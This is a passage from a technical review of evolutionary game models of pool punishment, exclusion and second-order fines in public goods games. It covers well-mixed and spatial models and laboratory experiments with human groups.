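Liu and colleagues call this a limit cycle in parts of the paper, but they prove only that each starting mix has its own loop, as in the optional game. A limit cycle is an isolated loop, and a stable one draws nearby paths towards it. The corner test from the bribery game confirms that the loops here are not isolated, since the product of the three ratios is exactly 1. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) makes the same distinction between games in which the starting mix fixes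 the size of the swings and games in which the population approaches a cycle along the edges.

The loops can be very wide. Liu and colleagues use a starting mix of 10 per cent cooperators, 80 per cent defectors and 10 per cent pool members in their simulations. From there, the pool grows to about 44 per cent of the population and later shrinks to 0.004 per cent, or one person in 25,000. A smaller population would probably lose its last pool member at that point, and defectors would then take over.

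With peer exclusion, at a cost of 0.4 per excluded defector and the same monitoring cost, the cycle along the edges attracts nearby paths. The product of the ratios is 6.3, because excluders have fewer defectors to pay for as they become more common, so their growth reinforces itself. The equations rule out the stable limit cycle that Liu and colleagues also infer inside the triangle. Dividing both rates by u(1 − u)z(1 − z) changes the speed along each path but not its course. The resulting flow expands at every point, at the rate 1.6/u, whereas the area inside a closed path would have to stay constant.

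### Why a threshold steadies the mix

With exclusion alone, the pool's growth rate relative to the outsiders doesn't depend on its own size, but with a threshold of 2 or more, it does. As the pool grows and defectors become rarer, more groups have too few defectors to reach the threshold. Pool members in those groups share the pot with defectors, so the advantage of joining shrinks. Cooperators' growth is limited in a similar way, since fewer groups exclude defectors when cooperators are common. These two effects damp the swings, and the population settles.

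Payoffs are lower in the stable coexistence, where everyone earns 1.28 at T = 2 and only 0.38 at T = 4, compared with an average of 1.5 over a closed loop. Liu and colleagues argue that switching sustains coexistence better than exclusion alone. Switching does make coexistence more stable, but a more tolerant pool leaves more defectors in the population.

The result for T = 1 depends on whether the count of defectors covers the whole group or only a player's co-players. The payoffs use the co-player count, so a lone defector has a count of zero and pays a fine, while everyone else has a count of one and receives a share as if the pool had excluded that defector. With four contributors, the group then pays out 14.4 from a pot of 12. If the count covers the whole group, T = 1 is identical to T = 0 and produces closed loops. The mixes at T = 2, 3 and 4 remain stable, with 59, 39 and 11 per cent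 cooperators.

### Excluding cooperators who do not pay

In *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in the public goods game*, Liu, Chen and Perc (2019) examine pools that only exclude. They find that a prosocial pool, which excludes defectors, keeps cooperators and defectors in the population through periodic oscillations. These oscillations stop if the pool also excludes cooperators who have not paid the fee.

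Such second-order exclusion is much more powerful than a second-order fine, under which a small group of punishers could not spread. Suppose the fee is 0.5 and there is no separate monitoring cost. A lone pool member among four cooperators excludes them all, takes the entire pot of 15 and earns 13.5, while each cooperator loses the contribution of 1. Whatever the mix of co-players, a pool member earns more than a cooperator or a defector would in the same position, so the pool takes over from any start that includes it. Everyone then earns 1.5.

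In the model, a lone pool member can thus seize what four others have produced. It is hard to see how one person could do this against the four who contributed most of the pot, or why those four would contribute again. The result is more plausible when the pool already has many members.

### When defectors can exclude too

Liu, Chen and Perc also consider antisocial excluders, who contribute nothing, pay for their own exclusion pool and keep contributors away from the pot. If a group contains both kinds of excluder, nobody receives anything. At the rest point of the closed loops, with both fees at 0.5, a rare antisocial excluder would earn about 4.6 while everyone else earns 1.5, so the loops do not persist once this strategy appears.

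Instead, the population follows a heteroclinic cycle. Antisocial excluders whose fee is below c replace cooperators. Ordinary defectors then replace the antisocial excluders because they avoid the fee, prosocial excluders replace the defectors, and cooperators replace the prosocial excluders. With these fees, the growth rates at the four corners imply that each round near this cycle lasts more than four times as long as the one before. Cooperators persist, but only in the same weak sense as in the bribery cycle.

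If both pools also exclude their own side's non-payers, a population of prosocial excluders is the only stable pure population. The antisocial pool gains no protection because, when nobody contributes, there is no pot from which to exclude anyone. Second-order fines, by contrast, can stabilize antisocial punishment pools. Prosocial excluders still need 76 per cent of the population to win when only the two kinds of excluder are present.

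*Nonlinear Dynamics of Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2026) considers defectors who exclude other defectors but not contributors. Excluders in this model act individually and pay for each person they exclude. Excluders who contribute always earn more than excluders who defect, so the ratio between the two groups moves in only one direction, which rules out a lasting cycle.

### When exclusion is feasible

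Exclusion helps only if having fewer users leaves more for each. In the lighthouse example, each contribution gives 0.6 to everyone allowed to use the lighthouse, so turning away defectors hurts them but gives contributors nothing extra. Pool members then earn 0.5 less than cooperators whatever the mix of strategies, and the population ends in universal defection, as it does with fines. Nobody can be excluded from benefits such as clean air. The models therefore fit irrigation water or a shared catch better than national defence.

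Exclusion must also succeed often enough for excluders to spread. Sasaki and Uchida allow each attempt to fail independently, so a defector who faces several excluders is less likely to escape. Failed attempts matter most when excluders are rare. With the payoffs above, a lone pool member who pays 0.5 can spread among defectors only if each attempt succeeds at least 64 per cent of the time, because every defector who escapes takes an equal share of the pot.

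In the exclusion-only game, a higher fee does not change the pool's share at the rest point, but it raises the defectors' share in proportion. When the total cost rises from 0.5 to 1, the defectors' share rises from 24 to 48 per cent and the average payoff falls from 1.5 to 1. For the switching pool, Liu and colleagues report that the three strategies still coexist when exclusion costs over four times as much as in their main example.

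A pool that excludes defectors has to identify them before it divides the pot, whereas one that fines can punish them whenever it finds them. The switching pool must also know how many defectors there are. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when identification takes time. Groups play ten rounds on average, and individual excluders pay to monitor the others. With r = 3 and groups of five, excluders can invade defectors if they act by the eighth round. If they act later, everyone ends up defecting. Cooperation is highest when they exclude defectors in the first round.

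*Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance* (2026) adds that rigid exclusion may damage a group's credibility and provoke retaliation. The pool models above include neither effect. In them, an excluded defector loses its share of one pot and joins the next group on the same terms as everyone else.

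## Finite populations and populations with fixed neighbours

The replicator equation leaves out chance and rare experiments with new strategies. Both can move a finite population out of a state that is stable under the equation. They can also favour an unexpected strategy. For example, cooperators took over in the simulations of *Revisiting institutional punishment in the N-person prisoner's dilemma*.

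### A population that moves between pure states

Sigmund and colleagues study a population of M players, usually 100, who copy one another under the Fermi rule. With a small probability, a player instead switches to another strategy at random. If these random switches are rare enough, imitation either spreads the new strategy to everyone or eliminates it before the next switch. Nearly all the time, then, everyone uses the same strategy, and the long-run outcome depends only on how likely a single player with a different strategy is to take over each such population.

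For two strategies, this probability is

ρ = 1/(1 + Σ exp(−λD_q)), with the sum running from q = 1 to M − 1.

Here λ is the imitation strength, and D_q is the sum of the newcomers' payoff advantages over the residents when there are 1, 2, …, q newcomers. If the two strategies always earn the same, every D_q is zero and ρ = 1/M.

Under strong imitation, players always copy whoever earns more and toss a coin if payoffs are equal. Newcomers therefore always take over if they are ahead at every stage, never if they are behind from the start, and half the time if they tie at first and lead afterwards. The last case arises when a single cooperator appears among non-participants. The cooperator has no partner and earns the same as everyone else, so the next change is equally likely to remove the cooperator or add a second. Once there are two, they can play and earn more than the non-participants.

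### Working out the long-run shares

Take the optional game of the running example, with a pool that fines only defectors. An experimenter picks each of the three absent strategies with probability 1/3, so the population leaves each pure state as follows:

| Everyone is a | Successful newcomer | Probability per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Defector | 1/3 |
| Defector | Non-participant | 1/3 |
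| Non-participant | Cooperator | 1/6 |
| Non-participant | Pool punisher | 1/6 |
| Pool punisher | Cooperator | 1/3 |

All other newcomers fail. In the long run, the population must enter each state as often as it leaves it. For pool punishers, a sixth of the non-participants' share of time must equal a third of the punishers' share, so the punishers' share is half the non-participants'. For defectors, a third of the cooperators' share must equal a third of their own, so the two shares are equal. The same reasoning makes the defectors' and non-participants' shares equal. Cooperators, defectors and non-participants therefore each have 2/7 of the time, and pool punishers have 1/7.

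In the finite population, people contribute 3/7 of the time, compared with 1/4 in the same game without pool punishers. The average income is 1.04, hardly more than the 1 that people earn by staying out. Under the replicator equation, everyone ends up staying out, because defectors are always present to exploit any revival of cooperation. In the finite population, the defectors have died out by the time everyone is staying out, so the next cooperators can prosper until someone tries defecting again.

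### Escaping from stable states

If the pool also fines cooperators as heavily as defectors, no newcomer can take over a population of pool punishers, so the population stays in that state permanently. In the replicator equation, universal non-participation is also permanent, and a population that starts with a quarter of each strategy ends there. In the finite population, half of all departures from non-participation lead to universal pool punishment. Starting from universal defection, the population needs 15 experiments on average to reach it. Leaving defection takes three, leaving non-participation takes another three, and the population makes an average of one extra round through cooperation, defection and non-participation, which adds nine.

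Compulsory games have no such route to cooperation. Without second-order fines, defectors prevail in the finite population, as they do in the replicator equation. With second-order fines, the equation has two stable outcomes, all punishers and all defectors, but Sigmund and colleagues find that defectors still prevail in the finite population unless imitation is weak.

This follows from the formula for ρ, which in the running example with M = 100 and λ = 0.1 gives a lone punisher about a 1 in 8,400 chance of taking over a population of defectors, and a lone defector about a 1 in 370 chance of taking over a population of punishers. The population is therefore all defectors about 96 per cent of the time and all punishers about 4 per cent. At λ = 1, a lone punisher's chance of taking over is below 1 in 10²³.

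Defectors have this advantage because they earn more than punishers until punishers exceed 61 per cent of the population. A fine above roughly 0.86 would lower the tipping point to about one half and reverse the long-run advantage. But with strong imitation, a population of defectors would still practically never leave that state.

### Peer punishers against pool punishers

In an optional game with peer punishers instead of pool punishers, the four strategies' shares of time are 2:2:2:(M + 2), where M is the population size and the last share belongs to peer punishers. With 100 players, the population consists of peer punishers 94 per cent of the time. Once nobody defects, peer punishers earn the same as cooperators, so a lone cooperator takes over with probability 1/100. Second-order peer fines would have no effect, because they require both a defector and a cooperator in the punisher's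 group, and the population never has more than two strategies at a time.

When both kinds of punisher are available and cooperators pay no fine, peer punishers come to dominate. A peer punisher who appears among pool punishers does not pay the fee, so peer punishment spreads until it replaces pool punishment. With 100 players, the long-run shares are 95 per cent for peer punishers and 0.3 per cent for pool punishers.

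With second-order fines, pool punishers prevail instead. The pool then also fines peer punishers, who have not paid into it, and no newcomer can take over a population of pool punishers. But rare pool punishers cannot displace peer punishers, so the population has to pass through non-participation first. Reaching pool punishment from universal defection therefore takes about 440 experiments on average instead of 15, because each spell of peer punishment lasts about 400. Everyone earns 1.3 under the pool, compared with about 1.95 on average when peer punishers prevail.

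The table compares the finite population under strong imitation with the replicator equation.

| Game | Second-order fines | Finite population | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory, pool | No | Defectors | Defectors |
| Compulsory, pool | Yes | Defectors | Pool punishers or defectors, depending on the start |
| Optional, pool | No | Pool punishers 1/7 of the time, each other strategy 2/7 | Everyone stays out |
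| Optional, pool | Yes | Pool punishers | Pool punishers or everyone out, depending on the start |
| Optional, peer | No | Peer punishers, 94% | Peer punishers with cooperators, or everyone out |
| Optional, both | No | Peer punishers, 95% | Pool punishers die out |
| Optional, both | Yes | Pool punishers | Depends on the start |

These results assume that players very rarely experiment. In simulations with λ = 10, experimenting in about 1 per cent of updates is enough to destroy cooperation under peer punishment, and most players then stay out. Pool punishment with second-order fines survives much higher rates of experimentation. Frequent experiments keep introducing cooperators and defectors. The pool fines both, whereas nothing reverses peer punishers' losses to cooperators.

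### When would-be defectors can see the pool

Players in these models do not know whether their group has a pool when they decide whether to contribute. In *Sanctions as honest signals* (Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues), players first decide whether to pay into the pool, then learn whether anyone has paid, and only then decide whether to contribute. The payment is a credible signal because the money is committed before anyone can cheat. Opportunists, who contribute only when their group has a pool, can therefore respond to it.

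In the main version, one payer is enough to run the pool, and every defector pays a fixed fine of 1.5. As described for the optional game, pool punishers and opportunists then form a stable mix that needs no second-order fines and pays both 1.3 on average. The opportunists' share of the population in this mix is

[G/(c(r − 1))]^(1/(N − 1)) = 0.35^(1/4) = 0.77.

About 73 per cent of groups contain at least one payer and therefore cooperate fully.

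Visible payments also remove the need for an option to stay out. Among defectors, opportunists have no pool to respond to and behave like defectors, so they can become common by chance. Once they exceed 57 per cent of the population and the rest are defectors, a lone punisher does better than everyone else, because it spends 1.7 and on average gets 3 times the share of co-players who respond from the public good. In simulations of a finite population, strong imitation leads almost immediately to the predicted mix. The method of pure states would miss this outcome, since neither strategy in the mix ever replaces the other. With weak imitation, the population keeps moving between pure states, and non-participants are the most common.

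The pool no longer needs second-order fines, which punish players who don't pay into it, to survive, but they still affect who pays. Without them, 77 per cent of players rely on other people's payments. With them, everyone pays, but the average income is still 1.3 because the extra fees cancel the gains from fuller cooperation. Second-order fines raise income only if each payer's cost falls as more players pay. When the payers split a fixed cost of 0.7, the average income is 1.65 without second-order fines and 1.86 with them.

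An opportunist who hasn't heard of the pool acts like a defector, so punishers and opportunists can coexist only if more than 57 per cent of players are informed. In the paper's example, about three quarters must be informed for this mix to also resist the other strategies.

The mix also depends on the fining rule. If fines grow with the number of punishers and one punisher's fine is smaller than a contribution, a lone punisher cannot deter anyone. In the running example, each punisher adds a fine of 0.7, so two are needed to deter an opportunist. Opportunists then earn more than punishers in every mix of the two unless the fee is below about 0.57, so the example's fee of 0.7 is too high. Even when a stable mix exists under this rule, compulsory participation can still end in defection, depending on the population's initial state.

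### Why neighbours matter

In the models so far, groups form at random, so cooperators benefit from fines whenever there are punishers. If people interact with and copy only their neighbours, cooperators and punishers can live in different places.

In *Evolutionary establishment of moral and double moral standards through spatial interactions*, Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010) found this effect with peer punishers. Cooperators and punishers form separate clusters surrounded by defectors, so they compete mainly through their borders with defectors, and punishers take over areas that cooperators lose. The effect also held in groups of up to 25, but they expect the punishers' advantage to disappear when everyone interacts with everyone else.

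Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, placed pool punishers on a square grid. Each player has four neighbours and takes part in five games, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. The five members of each group share the pot, and a defector pays a fixed fine in every group that contains at least one punisher. Cooperators pay no fine.

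To see what happens at the borders, suppose that two strategies meet along a straight line, with r = 2, c = 1, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.8 per game. The players next to the line earn the following totals from their five games:

| Border between | Earnings | Who advances |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators and defectors | 2.2 and 2.8 | Defectors |
| Punishers and defectors | 1.7 and −0.4 | Punishers |
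| Cooperators and punishers | 5 and 4.5 | Cooperators |

Each strategy beats one neighbour and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Once punishers have formed a cluster, they can gain ground from defectors even if they are rare in the whole population. In a well-mixed population, they would need to be common everywhere. Real borders are ragged, so the fines at which one side starts to advance differ from those in this calculation.

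In the simulations, pool punishment can therefore survive without second-order fines, though cooperators always invade punishers' territory where the two meet. With r = 2 and a fee of 0.01, raising the fine from 0.6 to 0.7 takes the population from universal defection to a mix of defectors and punishers, then to punishers alone, and then to a lasting cycle of all three strategies. Raising the fine further makes punishers rarer, because weaker defectors allow cooperators to take more territory from punishers.

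The pattern depends on r and the fee. At r = 3.8, cooperators can survive on the grid without punishment, and punishers help only if the fee is low enough. At r = 3.5 with a fee of 0.4, the three strategies coexist in a cycle if the fine exceeds 1.30, and at some lower fines, such as between about 0.61 and 0.66. But just below 1.30, the swings in their frequencies grow until one strategy disappears. Punishers take over if cooperators disappear first, and defectors take over if punishers disappear first.

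Small simulations can also end in the wrong state. With r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, a randomly started grid of 390 by 390 players ended with only punishers. But on the same grid, the cycle of all three strategies invaded the punishers' territory when both were present. For these values, a random start is reliable only if the grid is larger than about 1,500 by 1,500.

### Both kinds of punisher on a grid

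*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) added peer punishers to this model. When a peer punisher's fine and cost per defector equal the pool's fine and fee, pool punishers die out. Peer punishers have no expenses when no defectors are nearby, and their fines add up when several of them surround a defector.

Pool punishers survive only when peer punishment is weak, meaning that the peer fine and its cost are both a quarter as large. A peer punisher then spends as much as a pool punisher only when all four co-players defect. At r = 3.8, pool punishers survive alongside weak peer punishment only if the fee is below about 0.025, and in some of these cases they displace both cooperators and peer punishers.

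Peer punishers can also undermine pool punishers and let defectors win. With weak peer punishment, r = 2, a fee of 0.1 and a fine just below 0.98, a large enough block of pool punishers can push back defectors. But a single peer punisher or cooperator who appears inside the block can spread through it, because neither pays the fee. Peer punishers are too weak to hold off defectors, so defectors take over the whole population. Second-order fines would remove the peer punishers' advantage inside the block, but the model does not include them.

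### When everyone pays the same fine

The advantage of living apart depends on fines being local. In Perc (2012), *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders*, the pool fines offenders everywhere on the grid, whether or not they have punishers nearby. Each punisher pays a fee of 1, and cooperators pay a fraction of the defectors' fine.

Defectors now pay the same fine whether they face punishers or cooperators, so separation no longer favours punishers. The outcome then depends on whether the fine on cooperators exceeds the fee. In a pair of simulations where cooperators paid half the defectors' fine, cooperators eliminated punishers when the fine on defectors was 1.99, and punishers eliminated cooperators when it was 2.01. Second-order fines are therefore necessary again, as in the well-mixed population.

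Perc also checks whether the fees cover the cost of the fines, assuming that a fine costs the pool as much as the offender loses. Without cooperators, the pool covers its costs if defectors make up no more than fee/(fee + fine) of the population. With a fee of 1, this limit is one half at a fine of 1 and one third at a fine of 2.

Perc concludes that defectors threaten the pool's finances less than second-order free riders do, since the pool cannot be solvent with even a few cooperators present. But in this model, cooperators and punishers never coexist in the long run, so wherever cooperators survive, the pool has no members. Perc attributes this sharp switch to the simplifying assumption of unconditional fines. The model keeps fining people after the last punisher has gone. When cooperators pay only half the fine, this continued fining helps them survive among defectors, although nobody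 is funding it.

### A formula for fixed neighbours

In their 2024 theory of games on regular graphs, Wang and colleagues calculate when local interaction lets pool punishment succeed where it would otherwise fail. Everyone has the same number of neighbours, d, and payoffs influence copying only slightly. Copying alone makes neighbours more likely to use the same strategy. Even when a strategy is very rare, an average of 1/(d − 1) of its users' neighbours also use it, or one in three when d = 4. In a well-mixed population, this fraction would be close to zero.

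Their equation compares a strategy's payoff with the payoffs of its neighbours instead of the population average. For a fixed fine B imposed when a group has any punisher, rare punishers spread among defectors if

2B/(d + 1) > k + G.

With d = 4, r = 3, c = 1 and G = 0.7, pool punishers replace defectors only if the fine exceeds 2.75. No fine is large enough in a well-mixed population. With fixed neighbours and a fine above 2.75, cooperators then replace punishers and defectors replace cooperators, so strong fines prevent permanent defection but do not eliminate defectors. Peer punishers with a cost of 0.7 per fine need a fine above about 4.6, but defectors then disappear and peer punishers remain with cooperators.

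Fixed neighbours do not always help pool punishers, who at a fine of 1.2 need a larger starting share to beat defectors on the graph than in a well-mixed population. The theory assumes that a player's neighbours are not neighbours of one another, which rarely holds in close communities. Its predictions still agree qualitatively with the earlier grid simulations, in which payoffs influenced copying much more strongly.

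### Paying only when behind

Cooperators can invade pool punishers on a grid because the punishers always pay the fee. Ohdaira (2022), in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, makes the payment depend on how well a punisher is doing. The probability of paying is

(neighbours' average payoff − own payoff)/own payoff,

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. A punisher who earns 1 while the neighbours average 1.3 pays with probability 0.3, and one who earns at least as much as the neighbours pays nothing.

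Ohdaira simulates 1,000 players on a ring, each with four neighbours on average, who copy the neighbour with the highest payoff and can stay out of the game. The multiplication factor is 3, the fee is 0.3 and the fine is 1 per punisher. With an ordinary pool, cooperators take over almost the whole population. Under the new rule, punishers outnumber cooperators on a regular ring, while the two are about equally common on a random one, and average income is close to that under peer punishment.

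The rule works because it removes the fixed fee. Once defectors have gone and payoffs are equal, punishers stop paying and earn the same as cooperators. The pool then has the main advantage of peer punishment, but also its weakness, because nothing restores the number of punishers after cooperators replace some of them. An empty fund also no longer distinguishes punishers from cooperators, which would make second-order fines harder to apply. Ohdaira infers from the large number of punishers that the population would resist new defectors, but players in the simulation never try strategies at random, which would test this.

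In *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference*, Ohdaira (2026) lets cooperators, defectors and non-participants all punish, again with a probability that depends on how far behind they are in payoff. Antisocial punishment gains no advantage on regular, random or scale-free rings (in which a few players have many neighbours), and cooperators always come out ahead. This is plausibly because a contributor next to a successful defector is behind and therefore punishes, while the defector has little reason to. By contrast, antisocial pools with a fixed fee and second-order fines can sustain themselves once they are common.

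## Tests with human groups in the laboratory

If the models are right, people should stop paying into a pool that fines only defectors and keep paying into one that also fines non-payers. Where they can also use peer punishment, they should prefer it to the first kind of pool but not to the second. Several experiments have tested these predictions with volunteers, mostly students, who played public goods games for real money.

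### Paying when nobody enforces payment

The earliest experiment fits the models poorly. In 1986, Yamagishi's groups of four paid into a fund that fined the lowest contributor to the public good, although nobody was fined for not paying into the fund. Yamagishi's theory predicted that people who want everyone to cooperate, but doubt that others will do so unprompted, would pay for sanctions because they expect sanctions to increase cooperation. Players who trust others less should therefore pay more.

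Yamagishi later repeated the experiment with 48 same-sex groups of four Americans and obtained the same main results. The Americans trusted others more than the Japanese players had, and they cooperated more when there was no fund. The two nationalities did not differ in how much they paid into the fund, although the theory implied that they would.

Fining only the lowest contributor probably helped. Any player can escape the fine by giving slightly more than someone else, so even a modest fund can push contributions up. Players in Yamagishi's theory also anticipate what a fund will do, whereas players in the replicator equation respond to who earned more.

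### Peer or pool punishment in groups of five

Traulsen and colleagues designed their experiment to test the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Their 100 volunteers formed 20 groups of five, which stayed together throughout. In each round, a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join and decide whether to put €0.50 into a pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it among the participants.

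Six groups had only peer punishment, six had only pool punishment, and eight had both. The instructions called the pool the police. A peer punisher paid €0.50 to take €1 from one offender. A pool punisher paid €0.50 in advance, and each offender then lost €1 for every person who had paid. After 20 practice rounds, the groups played 10 rounds without second-order fines and 15 with them.

In the groups with only a pool, few players paid into it during the first 10 rounds. Once second-order fines began, payments rose sharply, and a majority of the group paid in 83 per cent of the last 10 rounds. Contributions to the public good also rose, but the average payoff fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51. A fully funded pool would have done little better, because full cooperation earns each player €1.05 and the fee leaves €0.55 of that, only €0.15 more than staying out.

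The eight groups with both kinds of punishment also chose pool punishment, the more expensive kind. Under second-order fines, a majority paid into the pool in 87.5 per cent of the last 10 rounds, and peer punishment almost disappeared. Everyone would have earned more if the whole group had switched to peer punishment, because it costs nothing once all contribute. But a member who stopped paying into the pool while the others continued would have saved €0.50 and lost €4.

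The prediction that peer punishers would dominate games without second-order fines was less accurate. In the eight groups with both options, players used little of either kind of punishment, and used the pool slightly more than peer punishment. In the groups with only peer punishment, a majority punished in just 27 per cent of the last 10 rounds. Part of this gap comes from measurement, because a player who would fine a defector but meets none looks the same as a cooperator who would never punish.

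All groups played without second-order fines first, so experience may have contributed to the rise in payments. Two later experiments avoid this problem, one by giving the two rules to different groups and the other by varying the order.

### Larger groups that choose their game

In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2015) studied 238 first-year students in Vienna, divided into 18 groups of 12 to 14. Each group played 50 rounds after 25 practice rounds. In each round, every player chose to join a public goods game without punishment, one with peer punishment or one with pool punishment, or to stay out. They played only with those who had chosen the same game.

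The payoffs resembled those in the running example. A contribution of 1 became 3 for the other participants, and staying out earned 0.5. Peer punishers paid 0.5 to impose a fine of 1 on one defector. Pool punishers paid a fee of 0.5, and each offender lost 1 for every participant who paid it. In nine groups, pool fines applied only to defectors, and in the other nine they applied to everyone who had not paid the fee.

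Players started out much the same under both rules, with a little over half choosing the peer game and about a third the pool game. By round 50 they had diverged:

| | Pool fines defectors only | Pool also fines non-payers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the pool game in round 1 | 31% | 36% |
| Chose the pool game in round 50 | 19% | 63% |
| Chose the peer game in round 50 | 48% | 33% |
| Paid the fee, of all choices of the pool game | 5% | 99% |
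| Contributed, of all decisions | 49% | 88% |

Six of the nine groups with second-order fines settled on the pool game, meaning that a majority chose it in each of the last 10 rounds. The other three settled on peer punishment. Without second-order fines, no group settled on the pool game, three settled on peer punishment and six did not settle on either.

Both predictions about the pool therefore hold. However, the pool without second-order fines did not collapse in the way the replicator equation describes, because it never became established. Players paid the fee to join it in only 54 of 1,149 decisions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about how quickly an established pool of this kind would decay.

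The pool's extra cost was small in practice. If everyone cooperates, each player earns 2 in the peer game and 1.5 in the pool game. Under the rule with second-order fines, players averaged 1.46 in the pool game and only 1.49 in the peer game, because 16 per cent of players in the peer game defected and the fines themselves cost money. Players who paid into the pool averaged 1.49, close to the pool game's maximum.

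Many players kept choosing the peer-punishment game, more than the theory suggests, but fewer of them punished than it suggests. Punishment made up 12 per cent of decisions in that game when the rival pool fined only defectors, and 9 per cent when it also fined non-payers. Punishers earned less than second-order free riders, the cooperators who left the fining to them, and their number fell as the number of defectors rose. The finite-population model predicts a population dominated by peer punishers, but most players in the peer game were second-order free riders.

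### When groups vote on the rule

Hilbe and colleagues let players choose between a pool that fines only defectors and one that also fines players who don't pay for a pool, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave each group one kind. The 125 participants, biology students in Kiel, formed 25 groups of five and played 35 rounds. The public goods game had the same contribution, multiplier and income from staying out as in Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, but the pool was cheaper. As in Hilbe and colleagues' learning model, one player could fund a pool alone, for €0.50 or €0.55, while five paid about €0.15 each. The fine was €1 per offence, so a player who neither paid nor contributed lost €2 under the wider rule. Before deciding whether to contribute, players learned whether anyone had paid for a pool.

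In the second block of 10 rounds, every group played five rounds under each rule. The table compares the results with the theoretical prediction for players who care only about their own payoff:

| | Defectors only: predicted | Defectors only: observed | Non-payers too: predicted | Non-payers too: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax | 26% | 9% | 100% | 88% |
| Contribute | 77% | 61% | 100% | 97% |
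| Average payoff | €0.73 | €0.63 | €0.90 | €0.86 |

The prediction fits the results for the wider rule well. Under the narrower rule, only about a third as many players paid into the pool as predicted, but contributions fell less than this shortfall would suggest. With 9 per cent of players paying, at most 46 per cent of rounds can have had a pool. At least 15 per cent of players must therefore have contributed when there was no pool and so no risk of a fine, which players in the model would never do.

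Second-order fines raised income by more than a third in this experiment but lowered it by about a third in the earlier one by Traulsen and colleagues. The price of the pool explains most of the difference. When everyone paid, the fee took nearly half of the gains from cooperation in the earlier experiment and about a seventh in this one.

Fifteen groups chose a rule for the last 15 rounds by binding secret ballot, and 12 of them chose the wider one. In the other 10 groups, each player could pick either pool in every round and played only with those who had picked the same one. All 10 of these groups had earned more under the wider rule, but in eight of them most players chose the narrower one at first. The share choosing the wider rule rose slowly, from 20 per cent in the first five rounds to 55 per cent in the last five.

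Groups that moved freely earned less because of the delay, averaging €0.64 a round against €0.86 for groups that voted. In questionnaires, players who could move said they had hoped that everyone would play fair without a pool. None of their groups managed this for all 15 rounds, and only one voting group did. Hilbe and colleagues suggest that a binding vote made players think about the whole series of rounds and about the group, since it constrained everyone else as well as the voter.

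Pool punishment has done less well in votes when it does not cover non-payers. In two earlier experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, players chose between peer sanctions and formal fines with this limitation. Peer sanctions did remarkably well, while the formal fines did poorly. The review *Punishment* (2019) finds that peer punishment, too, promotes cooperation better when a group decides on it by consensus.

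*The Individual-Team Discontinuity Effect on Institutional Choices* (Kamei and Tabero, 2022) compared teams with individuals in votes between formal and peer sanctions. Teams behaved more efficiently than individuals and voted for formal fines heavy enough to deter free riding.

### When the pool has a limited budget

In these experiments, as in the standard model, a single payment covers fines on any number of offenders. *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017) instead made the pool spend money to punish. Its 288 students played 15 rounds in groups of four. Each round, a player could put up to 20 tokens into a pot and up to 9 more into the punishment fund. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it out.

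In the first version, the fund spent one token for every token it took from an offender. It started with the worst offender, reduced that player's tokens to zero and moved on to the next until it ran out. If all four players paid in full, the fund held 36 tokens. A player who paid into the fund but was the only one to keep the 20 tokens would have had 44 tokens before punishment and 8 after it, compared with 32 for contributing. But if only one player paid, the fund could take only 9 tokens in total from three or four defectors.

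The groups played under one of four rules, which differed in whom the fund pursued:

| Whom the fund fines | Payments into the fund | Contributions to the public good |
|---|---|---|
| Low contributors only | Low | Low |
| Low contributors, then non-payers | Low | Low |
| Non-payers only | High | Low |
| Non-payers, then low contributors | High | High |

When the fund was used to fine defectors first, the money ran out before it reached the non-payers, so players stopped paying. When non-payers were fined first, there were soon few of them, and the rest of the fund could be spent on defectors. Fining non-payers first thus avoids the trade-off between the two kinds of fine in Salahshour's model, since the whole fund can be used against defectors once everybody pays.

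The order stopped mattering when Ozono and colleagues tripled the fund's spending power. Groups then contributed almost everything under either of the two combined rules, while a fund that fined only low contributors still failed. However, the most successful rule left groups no better off than the others, because the fund absorbed 9 of the 12 tokens that cooperation earned. Players who contributed and paid in full ended each round with 32 tokens, against 29 for players who did neither.

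Groups under the third rule paid into a fund that did nothing for the public good, and earned less than groups whose fund punished low contributors first or exclusively. As in the model of antisocial pools, second-order fines stabilized an institution that made its members worse off.

In Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016), *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*, five followers played a public goods game for 15 rounds and could each give 20 tokens a round to a leader. The leader could use the money to punish any follower and kept the rest, so a person in that position may want such a fund. In a second set of groups, the experimenters gave the leader money for punishment instead. Average contributions did not differ significantly between the two sets, but 8 of the 27 groups that funded their own leader contributed more than 80 per cent of the maximum, and none of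 the other 18 groups did.

The successful leaders mostly punished both defectors and followers who gave them nothing. Ten leaders did so, and their groups contributed more and supported them more than the groups of leaders who punished only defectors. Five leaders punished only those who failed to support them. These five earned about 43 tokens a round more than their followers, while leaders who punished both earned only 5 more. Ozono and colleagues did not assign these styles at random, so cooperative followers may also have made it easier for leaders to punish both.

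### Do players copy those who earn more?

Zhang and colleagues tested directly whether players copy better-paid strategies, as the replicator equation assumes. After each round, they showed players the payoffs of all strategies in their group and gave them 15 seconds to choose again. Players whose strategy had earned the most kept it 86 per cent of the time. Of the 2,850 decisions to switch, 71 per cent went to a strategy that had earned more, and 60 per cent to the highest-earning one.

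Zhang and colleagues class 79 per cent of the players as social learners, meaning that they switched to a better-paid strategy or stayed with the best one in at least nine tenths of their decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the study's totals, in which only about 75 per cent of all decisions fit that description.

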